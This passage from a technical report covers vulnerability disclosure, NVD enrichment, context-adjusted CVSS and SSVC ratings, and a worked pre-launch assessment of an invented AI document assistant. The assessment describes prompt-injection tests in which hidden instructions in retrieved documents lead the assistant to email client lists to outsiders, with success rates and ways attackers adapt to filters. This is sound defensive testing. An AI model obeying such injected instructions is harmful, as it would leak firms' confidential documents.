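Amazon's published criteria, as of 2025, were broader in that a flaw could get a CVE because it was going to become public. The flaw had to score at least 4.0 in CVSS, and if it wasn't going to become public, customers had to need to act or assess the impact. Researchers could therefore trigger a CVE by announcing a conference talk, even if Amazon had already fixed the flaw. Under all three policies, the provider judges the severity of its own flaw.

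### The National Vulnerability Database in late 2026

For years, the NVD was the place to check a supplier's severity score against an independent one. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, work that NIST calls enrichment. They fell behind after a contract lapsed in February 2024.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had publicly promised to clear it by September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000. NIST had no strategic plan for the database. Even for flaws in KEV, 34% of the entries the evaluators reviewed waited longer than one weekday.

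On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and in critical software. Other entries still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority. NIST (2026) also moved the backlogged entries from before 1 March into a "Not Scheduled" category, which shortens the queue but leaves those entries unanalysed. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry.

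In May the Inspector General expected this year's CVE total to pass 60,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, its best year, and the same output would cover fewer than half of this year's entries.

The Inspector General had questioned the value of the second scores that NIST stopped routinely adding in April. When the office's own evaluators scored flaws independently, their results agreed only 12% of the time. NIST answered that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. The 12% figure is a poor measure of those analysts. I also don't think it is a good reason to drop the second score, because if scorers disagree this often, a reader who sees only one score won't know about the disagreement.

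The change hurts hosted services most. Outsiders can usually test downloadable software, but they cannot test a flaw in a hosted service after the provider has fixed it, and NVD analysts work only from public information. A flaw that the provider fixes before anyone attacks it also won't be in KEV, so it is unlikely to get priority. Some independent ratings remain. The NVD scored SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw disclosed in June, and CISA still adds SSVC ratings. For the AI Foundry flaw, CISA recorded no exploitation, an automatable attack and total technical impact.

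Repairs to the system are at an early stage. In August, NIST asked for public comment on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for the quality of CVE data. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the framework has no targets or deadlines yet.

### Should publication be compulsory?

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues in its 2026 brief that voluntary disclosure has failed and that governments should require more disclosure. Providers decide which of their flaws count as critical, so the public data reflects their own judgement. Without a CVE, the US government can't use KEV to warn that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Researchers have found similar flaws in separately built clouds, often because these share open-source parts, but nobody is responsible for checking the other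 providers when one has a problem. Volunteers maintain a database of cloud flaws with Wiz's backing, but they cannot compel providers to contribute.

After the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, a US government review board recommended fuller disclosure. Providers still do not comprehensively disclose flaws that need no customer action.

The main argument against publishing every fixed flaw is that it would demand too much attention. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers don't want to spend time on CVEs that require no action from them. Large providers fix flaws constantly, and an entry for each would add to a database whose maintainers already can't keep up. Publication can also help attackers find similar weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

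These are fair objections to publishing everything, but they are much weaker against publishing flaws like CosmosEscape. Microsoft dealt with the attention problem by adding a column to its security guide that shows whether customers need to act, so customers can filter out the entries that require no action. The risk of exposing unrepaired weaknesses justifies a delay until the repair is complete, and by July 2026 Wiz had published the main steps anyway.

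A better threshold for disclosure than "critical" would be whether the flaw could have let one customer reach another's data. Customers rely on that separation but cannot test it, and this threshold depends less on the CVSS values a provider chooses. It would have covered CosmosEscape and left out most routine repairs. The provider would still have to answer honestly, so a legal duty to disclose would need some power to inspect its records.

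### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than US law. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements from December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

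The act covers products with digital elements, which include hardware and downloadable software. It covers a hosted service only if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A company that sells a smart camera must report exploited flaws in the cloud software it wrote to run the camera. If the company rents Cosmos DB to store the footage, the database is not part of its product, because it is an independent Microsoft service. Copilot is a harder case, because Microsoft also sells installed Office programs with features that depend on it.

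Cloud providers must also report significant incidents under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive. Both laws mainly cover attacks that have happened, but as far as Microsoft's logs show, only researchers used the CosmosEscape flaw. Microsoft would probably not have had to report it under either law, and the insurer would have learned of it from Wiz.

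## Adjusting a rating to its surroundings

The insurer had only three products to rank, so it could do the work by hand. A company with thousands of findings needs a procedure that an analyst or a program can repeat. The procedure combines a flaw's published severity with facts about the surrounding system to determine the flaw's criticality.

### Five questions about the system

The most obvious factor is how much the company would lose if an attack succeeded. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires cloud providers to grade the potential impact from N1 (minimal effects on government customers) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency).

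Reachability is whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code. *JAF* (2026), a paper on AI agents that triage cloud vulnerabilities, gives the example of an email client installed on a server that runs without a user. A flaw in the client may not matter there, because nobody opens email on that machine.

A system can be attacked from outside even if it has no direct route from the internet. FedRAMP distinguishes an internet-accessible machine, which accepts connections from outside, from an internet-reachable flaw, which data from outside can trigger. A database on a private network accepts no outside connections, but a malicious command typed into a web form can reach it through the application. The repairer's quote reaches the insurer's model in much the same way. The exploit for a container escape like NVIDIAScape arrives inside a container image, regardless of which connections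 the network allows.

The assessor also has to check what permissions the flawed program's service identity has and whether other weaknesses nearby would help an attacker get further. Existing controls count only if they block the attack in question. A payment limit protects the insurer against an inflated repair bill but doesn't stop the theft of claims files.

Adding these answers up, as AIVSS and CORTEX do with theirs, would be a mistake, because the value of the data behind a flaw hardly matters if no attacker can reach the flaw.

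### An attack path

An attack path is a sequence of steps from a place where an attacker can start to something worth taking, with each step making the next possible. A step can be a software flaw, an unsafe setting or an ordinary permission. Suppose the insurer's marketing website runs in the same cloud account as the claims assistant.

```
internet
  → marketing website     flaw scored 5.3: visitors can make the server fetch any address
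  → metadata service      returns the machine's credentials to requests from the machine
  → website's identity    may read every storage bucket in the account
  → claims files
```

Only the website flaw has a CVE, and its score is medium. If a scanner reported the other two weaknesses at all, it would list them as separate settings, perhaps in a different product. Together, the three weaknesses expose every customer's claim to anyone on the internet, so the website deserves attention before a flaw rated 9.8 on a machine from which an attacker can reach nothing else.

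Knowing the path also helps the insurer decide what to fix. Patching the website closes the path for now, but another flaw of the same kind would reopen it. If the insurer limits the website's identity to the website's own files, a later flaw there won't give access to the claims files either.

### What a fourfold rise does to "fix everything High"

Many companies have a simpler policy of fixing everything rated High or above by a set deadline. The fourfold rise in high and critical flaws that Datadog measured in cloud workloads in 2026 has made that much harder. Datadog dates its starting median of 4 to February, while Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports medians of 4 in May, 14 in June and 16 in November. Both can be right if the median stayed at 4 until May. Datadog's chart has a sharp jump after that month, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws.

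Researchers and their AI tools found flaws that were already in the libraries, which can't have become four times worse in a few months. The count therefore reflects discovery as much as danger. The flaws are still dangerous, because attackers can read the same announcements.

The count comes from a product that matches an application's libraries against lists of known flaws, so it leaves out unsafe settings and excessive permissions. Datadog also sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix, so it benefits from an alarming count. Its head of security advocacy, Andrew Krug, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploitable Vulnerabilities Present in 87% of Organizations* that "when almost everything is labeled 'critical,' nothing is", which is correct even though the argument helps sell those tools.

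For a company with 50 workloads, each with the median number of flaws, the list grows from 200 entries to 800. The work grows by less, because upgrading one library can close several entries in many workloads. But if the team can't keep up, a policy that treats all 800 alike leaves to chance whether the team fixes the most dangerous one first.

Installing every update automatically would shorten the list of vulnerabilities, but it carries some risk because criminals sometimes publish malicious versions of popular libraries. The community usually catches these within hours, so Datadog advises waiting before adopting a new release. Still, 60% of the organisations Datadog studied run library versions less than a day old.

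CISA's 2026 directive narrows the list instead. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the directive's four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations, with deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days. If the answer to all four questions is no, the flaw can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

### Four simple rules

Datadog's reassessment, which took the critical label away from most of the library flaws that had it, used four rules. According to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), they change a flaw's CVSS 3.1 vector as follows:

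- If the service isn't in production, all three kinds of damage become Low.
- If the service isn't exposed to the internet and the attack vector is Network, the vector becomes Local.
- If EPSS is below 1%, attack complexity becomes High.
- If attack code is public, exploit maturity becomes Proof-of-Concept, and otherwise Unproven.

Here is what the rules do to the flaw in the insurer's model server, which scores 9.8, assuming that attack code is public.

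| Where the server runs | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| In production, exposed to the internet, EPSS 1% or more | 9.3, critical |
| The same, but not exposed to the internet | 7.9, high |
| The same as the first row, but EPSS below 1% | 7.7, high |
| The same as the first row, but a test environment | 6.9, medium |

The rules are easy to apply and anyone can check them, but each can produce a wrong rating. A model server on a private network still processes text from strangers. A low EPSS estimate is not evidence that an attack is hard, as NVIDIAScape shows. Test environments sometimes hold real data. None of the rules covers what the service's identity can reach. Datadog's study started from flaws already labelled critical, so it could not find a medium flaw that should have been critical.

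### A dependency graph from 2016

Researchers have tried to collect context automatically since at least 2016, when Zhuang and Pydde introduced NCVS in *A Non-Intrusive and Context-Based Vulnerability Scoring Framework for Cloud Services*. They describe it as the first system of its kind. It sends test requests to a service and uses the logs and network traffic to identify which components depend on which. Network administrators supply the layout of servers and switches, or a tool generates it.

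NCVS builds a graph with an arrow from each component to whatever it depends on. It then applies PageRank, the method Google devised to rank web pages, which gives a component a high value if many other important components depend on it. A flaw's score is based on the values of all the components that contain it, and one version multiplies that score by the flaw's CVSS score.

Zhuang and Pydde illustrate the idea with Hadoop, software that spreads data processing over many machines. A flaw in Hadoop's coordinating server had a CVSS score of 8.4, and a flaw in the network's core switch scored 7.4. The cluster had a backup coordinator, but all outside traffic went through the switch, so Zhuang and Pydde would fix the switch first. This reasoning suits an accidental failure better than an attack, because the backup coordinator ran the same flawed software, so an attacker who could stop one could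 presumably stop both.

They also tried NCVS on ten flaws in a laboratory cluster with 16 servers and 8 switches. It ranked a switch flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 above a Hadoop flaw with a score of 9.8. They then assumed that the ten flaws had taken every server down, repaired them one at a time in the order each system ranked them, and counted the working servers. The cluster recovered faster in the NCVS order.

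That test favours NCVS because it counts working servers, and the graph ranks flaws by how much else depends on the component. The test does not measure theft. A forgotten notebook that no other component uses would rank near the bottom even if its identity could read every customer's claim.

### Does the program ever run the flawed code?

Much of the later work is on the narrower question of whether a reported flaw applies at all. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) review this work in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* before presenting their own study. In one experiment, checking which functions call each other removed 81% of the false alarms from npm audit, a scanner for JavaScript libraries. In another, more than 80% of default alerts about public access to over 1,000 storage buckets were false.

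*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) gives a similar result for twelve popular projects written in Go. Scanners reported 121 flaws, and an automated check of the calls confirmed 31 of them. The check was possible because Go's vulnerability database names the flawed functions, which most advisories for other languages don't do.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how well language-model agents can read a project's code and decide whether a flaw in one of its libraries affects the project. Goldberg and Engelberg report that the best agents score about 80% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Companies including Wiz, Upwind and Microsoft sell agents that re-rate findings based on their surroundings, but none has published a reproducible evaluation of whether the new ratings are right.

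### Ten thousand findings, rated again

Goldberg and Engelberg, who work for Sola Security and tested its system, tried to fill part of that gap. They took 9,967 findings that two commercial cloud security platforms had rated High in eight live environments. Almost all the re-rated findings were on AWS. The platforms' ratings ignored context. In a wider set of 99,073 findings, each of 599 rules always gave the same severity, whatever it was applied to.

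An AI agent investigated each finding. It hypothesized how an attacker would exploit the weakness, then looked for evidence in the flagged resource, its neighbours in a graph of the environment, and the data of other security products. One finding concerned a firewall setting that let any address connect to an administrative port. The agent found that the setting applied only to load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and that these all accepted only internal traffic. It lowered the rating from High to Medium, but no further, because someone already inside the network could still connect.

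The agent had rules about what counts as evidence. Encrypting stored files, for example, does not make up for a publicly readable bucket, because every permitted reader receives the decrypted file. A search that finds nothing does not prove safety, since the data may never have been collected. If the agent ran out of budget before reaching a conclusion, the rating did not change.

The agent lowered the ratings of 58.5% of the findings, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. It changed ratings for a small number of reasons, and in 4,772 cases the deciding fact could be checked by querying the cloud provider.

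| Deciding fact | Share of the 4,772 | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is attached to nothing | 32.3% | Lower |
| It is not reachable from the internet | 25.4% | Lower |
| A public exposure is real | 19.4% | Raise |
| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lower |
| It admits only specific sources | 7.5% | Lower |
| An account-wide setting blocks the problem | 3.0% | Lower |

Of the 138 rules behind these findings, 62 led to lower ratings in some cases and higher ones in others, and 57 of those 62 did so within a single environment. A platform therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a better default severity for each rule.

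Goldberg and Engelberg checked the agent's facts by querying AWS directly instead of using the agent's graph. The live state matched the deciding fact for 99.4% of the findings they could check this way. If every finding they couldn't check were wrong, the figure would be 81.8%. The check covered one of the two platforms and five types of resource.

This is good evidence that the agent rarely invented facts, but much weaker evidence that its new ratings were right. The agent could be right that a load balancer is internal and still be wrong to choose Medium. Nobody compared the ratings with those of human analysts or a rival system, or with later attacks. Goldberg and Engelberg estimate that a tool reading only the flagged resource would have had the deciding fact for at most 51.0% of the ratings, and a tool reading a single product's graph would have had it for at most 80.8%. They calculated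 these limits from the agent's own records and did not run a simpler tool. A comparison with something like Datadog's four rules would have shown whether the agent is worth its cost.

Two runs of the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed 91.2% of the time on the type of reason behind a rating. This shows that the categories are clear, but not that the reasons are sound. The study also started with findings already rated High, so it would have excluded the insurer's website flaw, which scored 5.3.

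### When the context is wrong

The main objection to adjusting ratings this way is that people stop looking at a flaw once its rating is lowered. An analyst wastes an afternoon on a flaw wrongly rated High, but one wrongly rated Low may stay open for months.

The errors that Goldberg and Engelberg found appear to be wrongly lowered ratings, which are the dangerous kind, because the live check contradicted 24 ratings but confirmed all 181 raised ratings that it could decide. The 24 ratings concerned only three resources, so one wrong fact can lower several ratings. The check also could not detect facts that the agent missed, such as a second route to the same server.

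The agent's rules make this worse. One compensating fact is enough to lower a rating, while raising one takes positive evidence of greater danger and a search for anything that might block the attack. The difference is partly justified, because a High rating already assumes considerable danger and a partial safeguard lowers it by only one level. But Goldberg and Engelberg themselves observe that showing a finding to be safe means ruling out every path to it, and by that standard one compensating fact is not enough.

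Tools that trace function calls can also wrongly mark much of a program's code as unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used the code analysis tool Joern to map the calls in two Python programs, then ran the programs to see which functions were used. In asciinema, the analysis marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. All five security findings that the analysis would have dismissed were in code that ran.

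Python programs often pass functions as values, which makes calls hard to trace from the source code. One missing link can hide every function that is reachable only through it. Adding four links to the map of asciinema would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. These error rates aren't typical, because the researchers chose programs on which Joern and a hand-made map disagreed. Still, much AI software, including LiteLLM and vLLM, is written in Python.

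Context can also be accurate when recorded but wrong a week later. In one of Goldberg and Engelberg's cases, a service with a vulnerable package had no running copies, so the agent lowered the finding to Medium. Companies often switch off idle AI services to save on GPUs and start them again within minutes. Such facts can affect how quickly a provider should act. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a provider of a service in the second-strictest class should reduce the impact of an N5 flaw within 2 days if an attacker could probably exploit it from the internet, but has 16 days if exploitation is unlikely. For an N3 flaw, the deadlines are 16 and 128 days.

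### Limiting the damage

One safeguard is to allow the answer "unknown". Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the call map looks incomplete around a function. The rule reclassified 62 of the 113 wrongly dismissed functions in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five security findings. A better default is to keep the original rating until someone produces evidence for a lower one. FedRAMP does this for automation by requiring providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

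A company can also set a minimum urgency that context cannot lower. Under CISA's directive, according to Tenable, a flaw in KEV that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline even on a machine with no internet exposure. FedRAMP tells providers to fix flaws in KEV by CISA's deadlines even if other measures already block the attack. But such deadlines can be hard to meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he doubts agencies can meet them, CyberScoop reports.

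Whoever lowers a rating should record the fact that justified it, so that a change in that fact reopens the finding. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that CISA's deadlines already change with the facts, so taking a system off the internet can alter its deadline. FedRAMP expects providers to re-examine systems that are likely to change, at least every 14 days in its second-strictest class and every 7 in its strictest. Even a week is a long gap for an AI service that starts on demand, so an automatic check at each start would be safer.

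Analysts can also test the lowered ratings by re-examining a random sample by hand. If they check 60 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Among the roughly 5,800 findings that Sola's agent lowered, that would still allow for almost 300 wrong ratings. To lower the limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 without finding a mistake.

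## A worked assessment of an AI service before deployment

A company about to launch an AI service usually has to deal with several weaknesses at once, both in its own code and in other people's. Marlow, the company in this example, is invented, as are its service and test results, but its five weaknesses are modelled on real ones.

Marlow has built a document assistant for six client law and accounting firms. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches that firm's documents and writes an answer, which it can also email. Before launch, Marlow lists its assets, grades the data, marks the points where trust changes, lists the threats, tests the system, rates its findings and decides what to fix. Marlow repeats parts of this assessment whenever the model or its permissions change.

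### Which guidance is binding

Marlow draws on five sets of AI security guidance, none of which it is legally required to follow. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard known as EN 304 223, is the closest to a general rulebook. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard, but a company has to follow it only if it has promised to, usually in a contract. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British government's code of practice, which is also voluntary.

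OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks, on 3 August. Its AI Security Verification Standard, version 1.0, has 191 testable requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most live systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a longer list, the AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247 control objectives and comes with materials for auditors.

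NIST's guidance is unfinished. The agency plans "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that its title follows a September 2026 executive order telling US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The planned overlays for language model assistants and for single agents would both suit Marlow, but so far NIST has released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, a category that does not include Marlow's assistant.

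The only binding document is CISA's 2026 patching directive, which applies to US federal agencies. Inside Privacy expects the directive's terms to reach contractors and cloud providers through their contracts or FedRAMP. Marlow has no government customers, so it can use the directive for comparison.

### Inventory and data

ETSI requires an inventory of assets that includes the connections between them, so Marlow's inventory records what each component is and what it can reach.

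| Component | What it does | What it holds or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A cloud provider runs it and Marlow sends requests | Every prompt, plus long documents that Marlow uploads, which stay in the provider account for 30 days |
| Retrieval store | Holds all six firms' documents, each labelled with the firm's name | Every document |
| AI gateway | Passes requests to the provider; the firms' own software can call it over the internet | Marlow's provider key |
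| Service identity | The cloud account under which the assistant acts | Every storage bucket in Marlow's project, including billing records and backups |
| Email tool | Searches the user's mailbox and sends messages | The user's mail |
| GPU cluster | Reads scanned pages and runs document classifiers that the firms supply as container images | Documents from every firm whose work is on the same server |

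A diagram of the system tends to leave out entries like the 30-day copies. A developer used the model provider's upload feature for client documents too long to send in a prompt. No one at Marlow decided to keep them there, because the feature keeps files by default.

Marlow then grades the data. ETSI makes the people who control it responsible for checking that the system's intended use suits the data's sensitivity. Marlow uses four grades: public, internal, client confidential, and credentials. Prompts and logs count as client confidential because they contain passages from documents. A credential gets the grade of the most sensitive thing it gives access to, so the provider key ranks with the documents in the provider account.

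Two of the law firms sometimes act for opposite sides in the same dispute, which changes the grading. A leak from one client firm to another could do more harm than a leak to a stranger, who might not know why the document mattered.

### Trust boundaries and threats

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from one party's control to another's. For each boundary, Marlow asks which software enforces it.

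| Boundary | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders' documents entering the prompt | Nothing reliable, since the model reads instructions and data as one text |
| One firm's documents and another's | A label that the model fills in when it searches |
| The assistant and the outside world | The model, which chooses whom to email |
| The firms' software and the gateway | The gateway's check of the caller's key |
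| The firms' container images and the GPU server | The container software |

The second and third rows are design errors. Each search request the model writes names the firm whose documents should be searched, and the application accepts that name without checking it. A model that follows an injected instruction can therefore name a different firm. The application should instead take the firm's name from the user's login. ETSI requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be limited to what its function needs, and the assistant never needs two firms' documents in one answer.

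Marlow starts the threat list with OWASP's ten risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs. The next three are flaws in third-party components, poisoned data or models, and runaway use of resources. The last four are false information, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the data stores used for retrieval, and careless use of a model's output by other software. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which sponsors the project, calls this the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

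Neither OWASP's list nor ETSI's standard would be enough alone. ETSI's provision on threat modelling names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which all concern training data, and Marlow trains no models. ETSI's standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, while OWASP's list ranks it first. But OWASP's list has no obvious place for a gateway that sends requests wherever a user tells it to, which is an ordinary web flaw. Marlow therefore also runs an ordinary vulnerability scan and reviews the permissions of every service identity.

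It ends up with five findings that need a rating.

| Finding | Detail | Section on the real case |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched container toolkit | Version 1.17.7 on shared GPU servers | "NVIDIAScape: an escape from a container onto a shared GPU server" |
| Over-broad agent identity | Can read every bucket in the project | "Vertex AI: agents that inherit too many permissions" |
| Injection through retrieved documents | A document can make the assistant email data out | "EchoLeak and Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws" |
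| Gateway request flaw | LiteLLM 1.83.7 sends the provider key to an address the caller chooses | "LiteLLM, Flowise and AWS Multi Model Server: ordinary flaws in AI software" |
| Shared prompt cache | All firms' requests reach the provider under one key | "Leaks between customers through shared caches and GPU memory" |

### Testing a system whose answers vary

The scan finds the flaws in the toolkit and the gateway from their version numbers, and a review of permissions finds the problem with the identity. The prompt injection needs a different kind of test because a language model can refuse an instruction on one attempt and follow the same instruction on another.

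Marlow's testers write 40 documents, each with a hidden instruction to email the firm's client list to an outside address. They test each document 25 times by asking an ordinary question that retrieves it, each time in a new conversation. The assistant sends the email in 31 of the 1,000 trials, or 3.1%.

One document worked 24 times out of 25, another worked 7 times, and the other 38 never worked. An attacker who can experiment will send the document that works best, so the number to record is 96%, not the average.

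Marlow then adds a filter for suspicious instructions and repeats the test. This time the assistant sends no emails in 1,000 trials. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%.

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)        (roughly 3/n when n is large)
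```

The last column shows what that limit would mean against an attacker who tries 100 times.

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that 100 attempts include a success, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The result in the second row holds for any number of attempts. If testers make *n* attempts without success, the data are still compatible with a 95% chance that an attacker gets in at least once in *n* attempts. To bring that 95% down to 5%, testers need about 60 times as many attempts as they expect from the attacker. Sending a document takes an attacker almost no effort, so 100 attempts is a modest assumption.

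Even these figures are too favourable to Marlow, because they assume that the trials resemble the attack. The 1,000 trials used only 40 wordings, all written before the filter existed. Although none of the 40 got through, up to 7.2% of similar wordings still could. An attacker who meets the filter will also write new documents to get past it, and the trials included no such documents. Once a defence is added, testers should write new attacks aimed at it. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills, which helps here because the people who built the filter will tend to think of attacks it already stops. But the standard does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable success rate.

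A single success is different. It proves that the path is open, and no number of failures afterwards cancels it.

Marlow can avoid most of this statistical trouble by also testing the application as if the model had already been fooled. The testers replace the model with a short script that always requests the worst available action, which is to search another firm's documents and email them to a stranger. The application's code responds the same way every time, so a few tests of each rule are enough. Here the application carries out every request, which confirms both design errors. Bargury similarly advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

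### Scoring the five findings

The table gives each finding's CVSS 4.0 base vector, with one metric in each column. Under AV, N means Network and L means Local. In the other columns, N means None, L means Low and H means High, while P means Present under AT (Attack Requirements) and Passive under UI.

| Finding | AV | AC | AT | PR | UI | VC | VI | VA | SC | SI | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
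| Toolkit | L | L | N | L | N | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Identity | N | L | N | L | N | H | N | N | H | N | N |
| Injection | N | L | N | N | P | H | L | N | H | L | N |
| Gateway | N | L | N | L | N | L | N | N | N | N | N |
| Cache | N | L | P | L | N | L | N | N | N | N | N |

For the toolkit, the vulnerable system is the GPU server, and the subsequent systems are the other firms' containers on it. An attacker with permission to supply an image takes over both.

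To exploit the identity finding, a Marlow developer, or an intruder using an ordinary developer login, must change the assistant's code. Only the assistant uses the retrieval store, so under FIRST's rule the two count as one system, and the loss of client documents is scored under VC. The billing records and backups belong to other systems, so their loss is scored under SC.

The attacker needs no account for the injection, and user interaction is Passive because the employee who asks the question takes part unknowingly. The assistant leaks documents (VC:H) and mail (SC:H), and it can send messages in the employee's name (SI:L).

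The gateway flaw has the usual vector for a score of 5.3, with only a Low loss of confidentiality. The cache flaw has the same impact but also an attack requirement, because the attacker must guess the opening of another firm's prompt while the provider still stores it. Marking its attack complexity as High too would not change its score.

A calculator uses FIRST's lookup table to convert each vector into a score. Debian's *constants4.py* contains a copy of the table, and FIRST and Red Hat (2023) published the method as code.

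- The toolkit's vector belongs to a set whose worst member scores 9.4.
- Marlow's vector is two steps milder than that member, since its attack vector is Local and the worst member's is Network (Adjacent lies between them). A vector in this set can be at most four steps milder in ease of access.
- The next set down in ease of access scores 8.6, which is 0.8 lower. Two steps of four is half of that, or 0.4.
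- The method averages this reduction over five groups of metrics. The other four contribute nothing, so the reduction is 0.08.
- 9.4 − 0.08 = 9.32, which rounds to 9.3.

The disputed choice of attack vector also matters less under CVSS 4.0. Under version 3.1, NVIDIAScape scored 8.8 with Local, 9.0 with Adjacent and 9.9 with Network. Under version 4.0, with the other metrics in this vector string unchanged, the scores are 9.3, 9.4 and 9.4.

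Marlow then sets exploit maturity to Proof-of-Concept for all five attacks, because researchers have published a working method for each and nobody has attacked Marlow's service, which has not launched. For the gateway, it also corrects the impact ratings to High, because the stolen key is a complete credential (MVC:H) and opens the provider account, where client documents are stored for 30 days (MSC:H).

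| Finding | Base score | With threat and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | 9.3, critical | 8.5, high |
| Injection | 8.4, high | 7.1, high |
| Identity | 8.3, high | 7.0, high |
| Gateway | 5.3, medium | 7.0, high |
| Cache | 2.3, low | 1.3, low |

Assessors should check these scores by entering the vectors in NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*, because a mistake in one metric is easy to make and hard to notice in the final score.

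The adjustment for exploit maturity lowers some scores much more than others. It takes 0.8 points off the toolkit's score. If a team marked the gateway's flaw "proof of concept" without also correcting the damage rating, the gateway's score would fall by 3.2 points to 2.1. That would move a flaw that exposes every firm's recent uploads from medium to low.

### SSVC, the federal deadlines and AIVSS

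Marlow next goes through the decision tree in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* guide (2022). The tree rates the importance of the affected system by how essential it is to the organisation's mission and how far a failure would harm the public. The assistant is Marlow's only product, so the rating is high for all five findings. Exploitation is also "proof of concept" for all five, so two questions remain.

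| Finding | Can attackers automate it? | Technical impact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | No | Total | Attend |
| Injection | Yes | Total | Attend |
| Identity | No | Total | Attend |
| Gateway | No, they need a key | Partial | Track* |
| Cache | No | Partial | Track* |

Unlike CVSS, SSVC can account for an attack that works only some of the time. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines partial impact to include "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control". The injected document works 96% of the time, so its impact is plainly Total. If better defences cut that rate to one in a thousand, Partial would be fair, but the outcome would still be Attend because anyone can automatically send a document to every client firm.

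Track* is too low a priority for the gateway's flaw. SSVC's technical impact covers only the software that contains the flaw, and the attacker takes just one secret from the gateway. It doesn't cover the other systems that secret opens, so the decision tree gives the gateway's flaw the same outcome as a leak that lets an attacker confirm guesses.

CISA's directive covers only the toolkit and the gateway, since the other three findings have no CVE. The toolkit's flaw is not in KEV, the cluster is not exposed to the internet, attackers cannot automate the attack, and the impact is total. For that combination, CERT/CC gives the deadline as the next scheduled system upgrade, the slowest available, even though this finding has the highest CVSS score. The gateway is exposed to the internet, but the impact of its flaw is partial, so its deadline is 60 days. A federal agency that knew only these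 four facts about the toolkit could run untrusted container images on the vulnerable servers for months and still comply.

AIVSS applies to the two findings that concern what the agent can do. Marlow's assistant gets the same ten factor scores as the insurer's claims assistant, for a total of 5.0. With the default multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, OWASP's formula raises the base score by 48.5% of the gap between it and 10.

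- Identity: 8.3 + 0.485 × 1.7 = 9.1, critical
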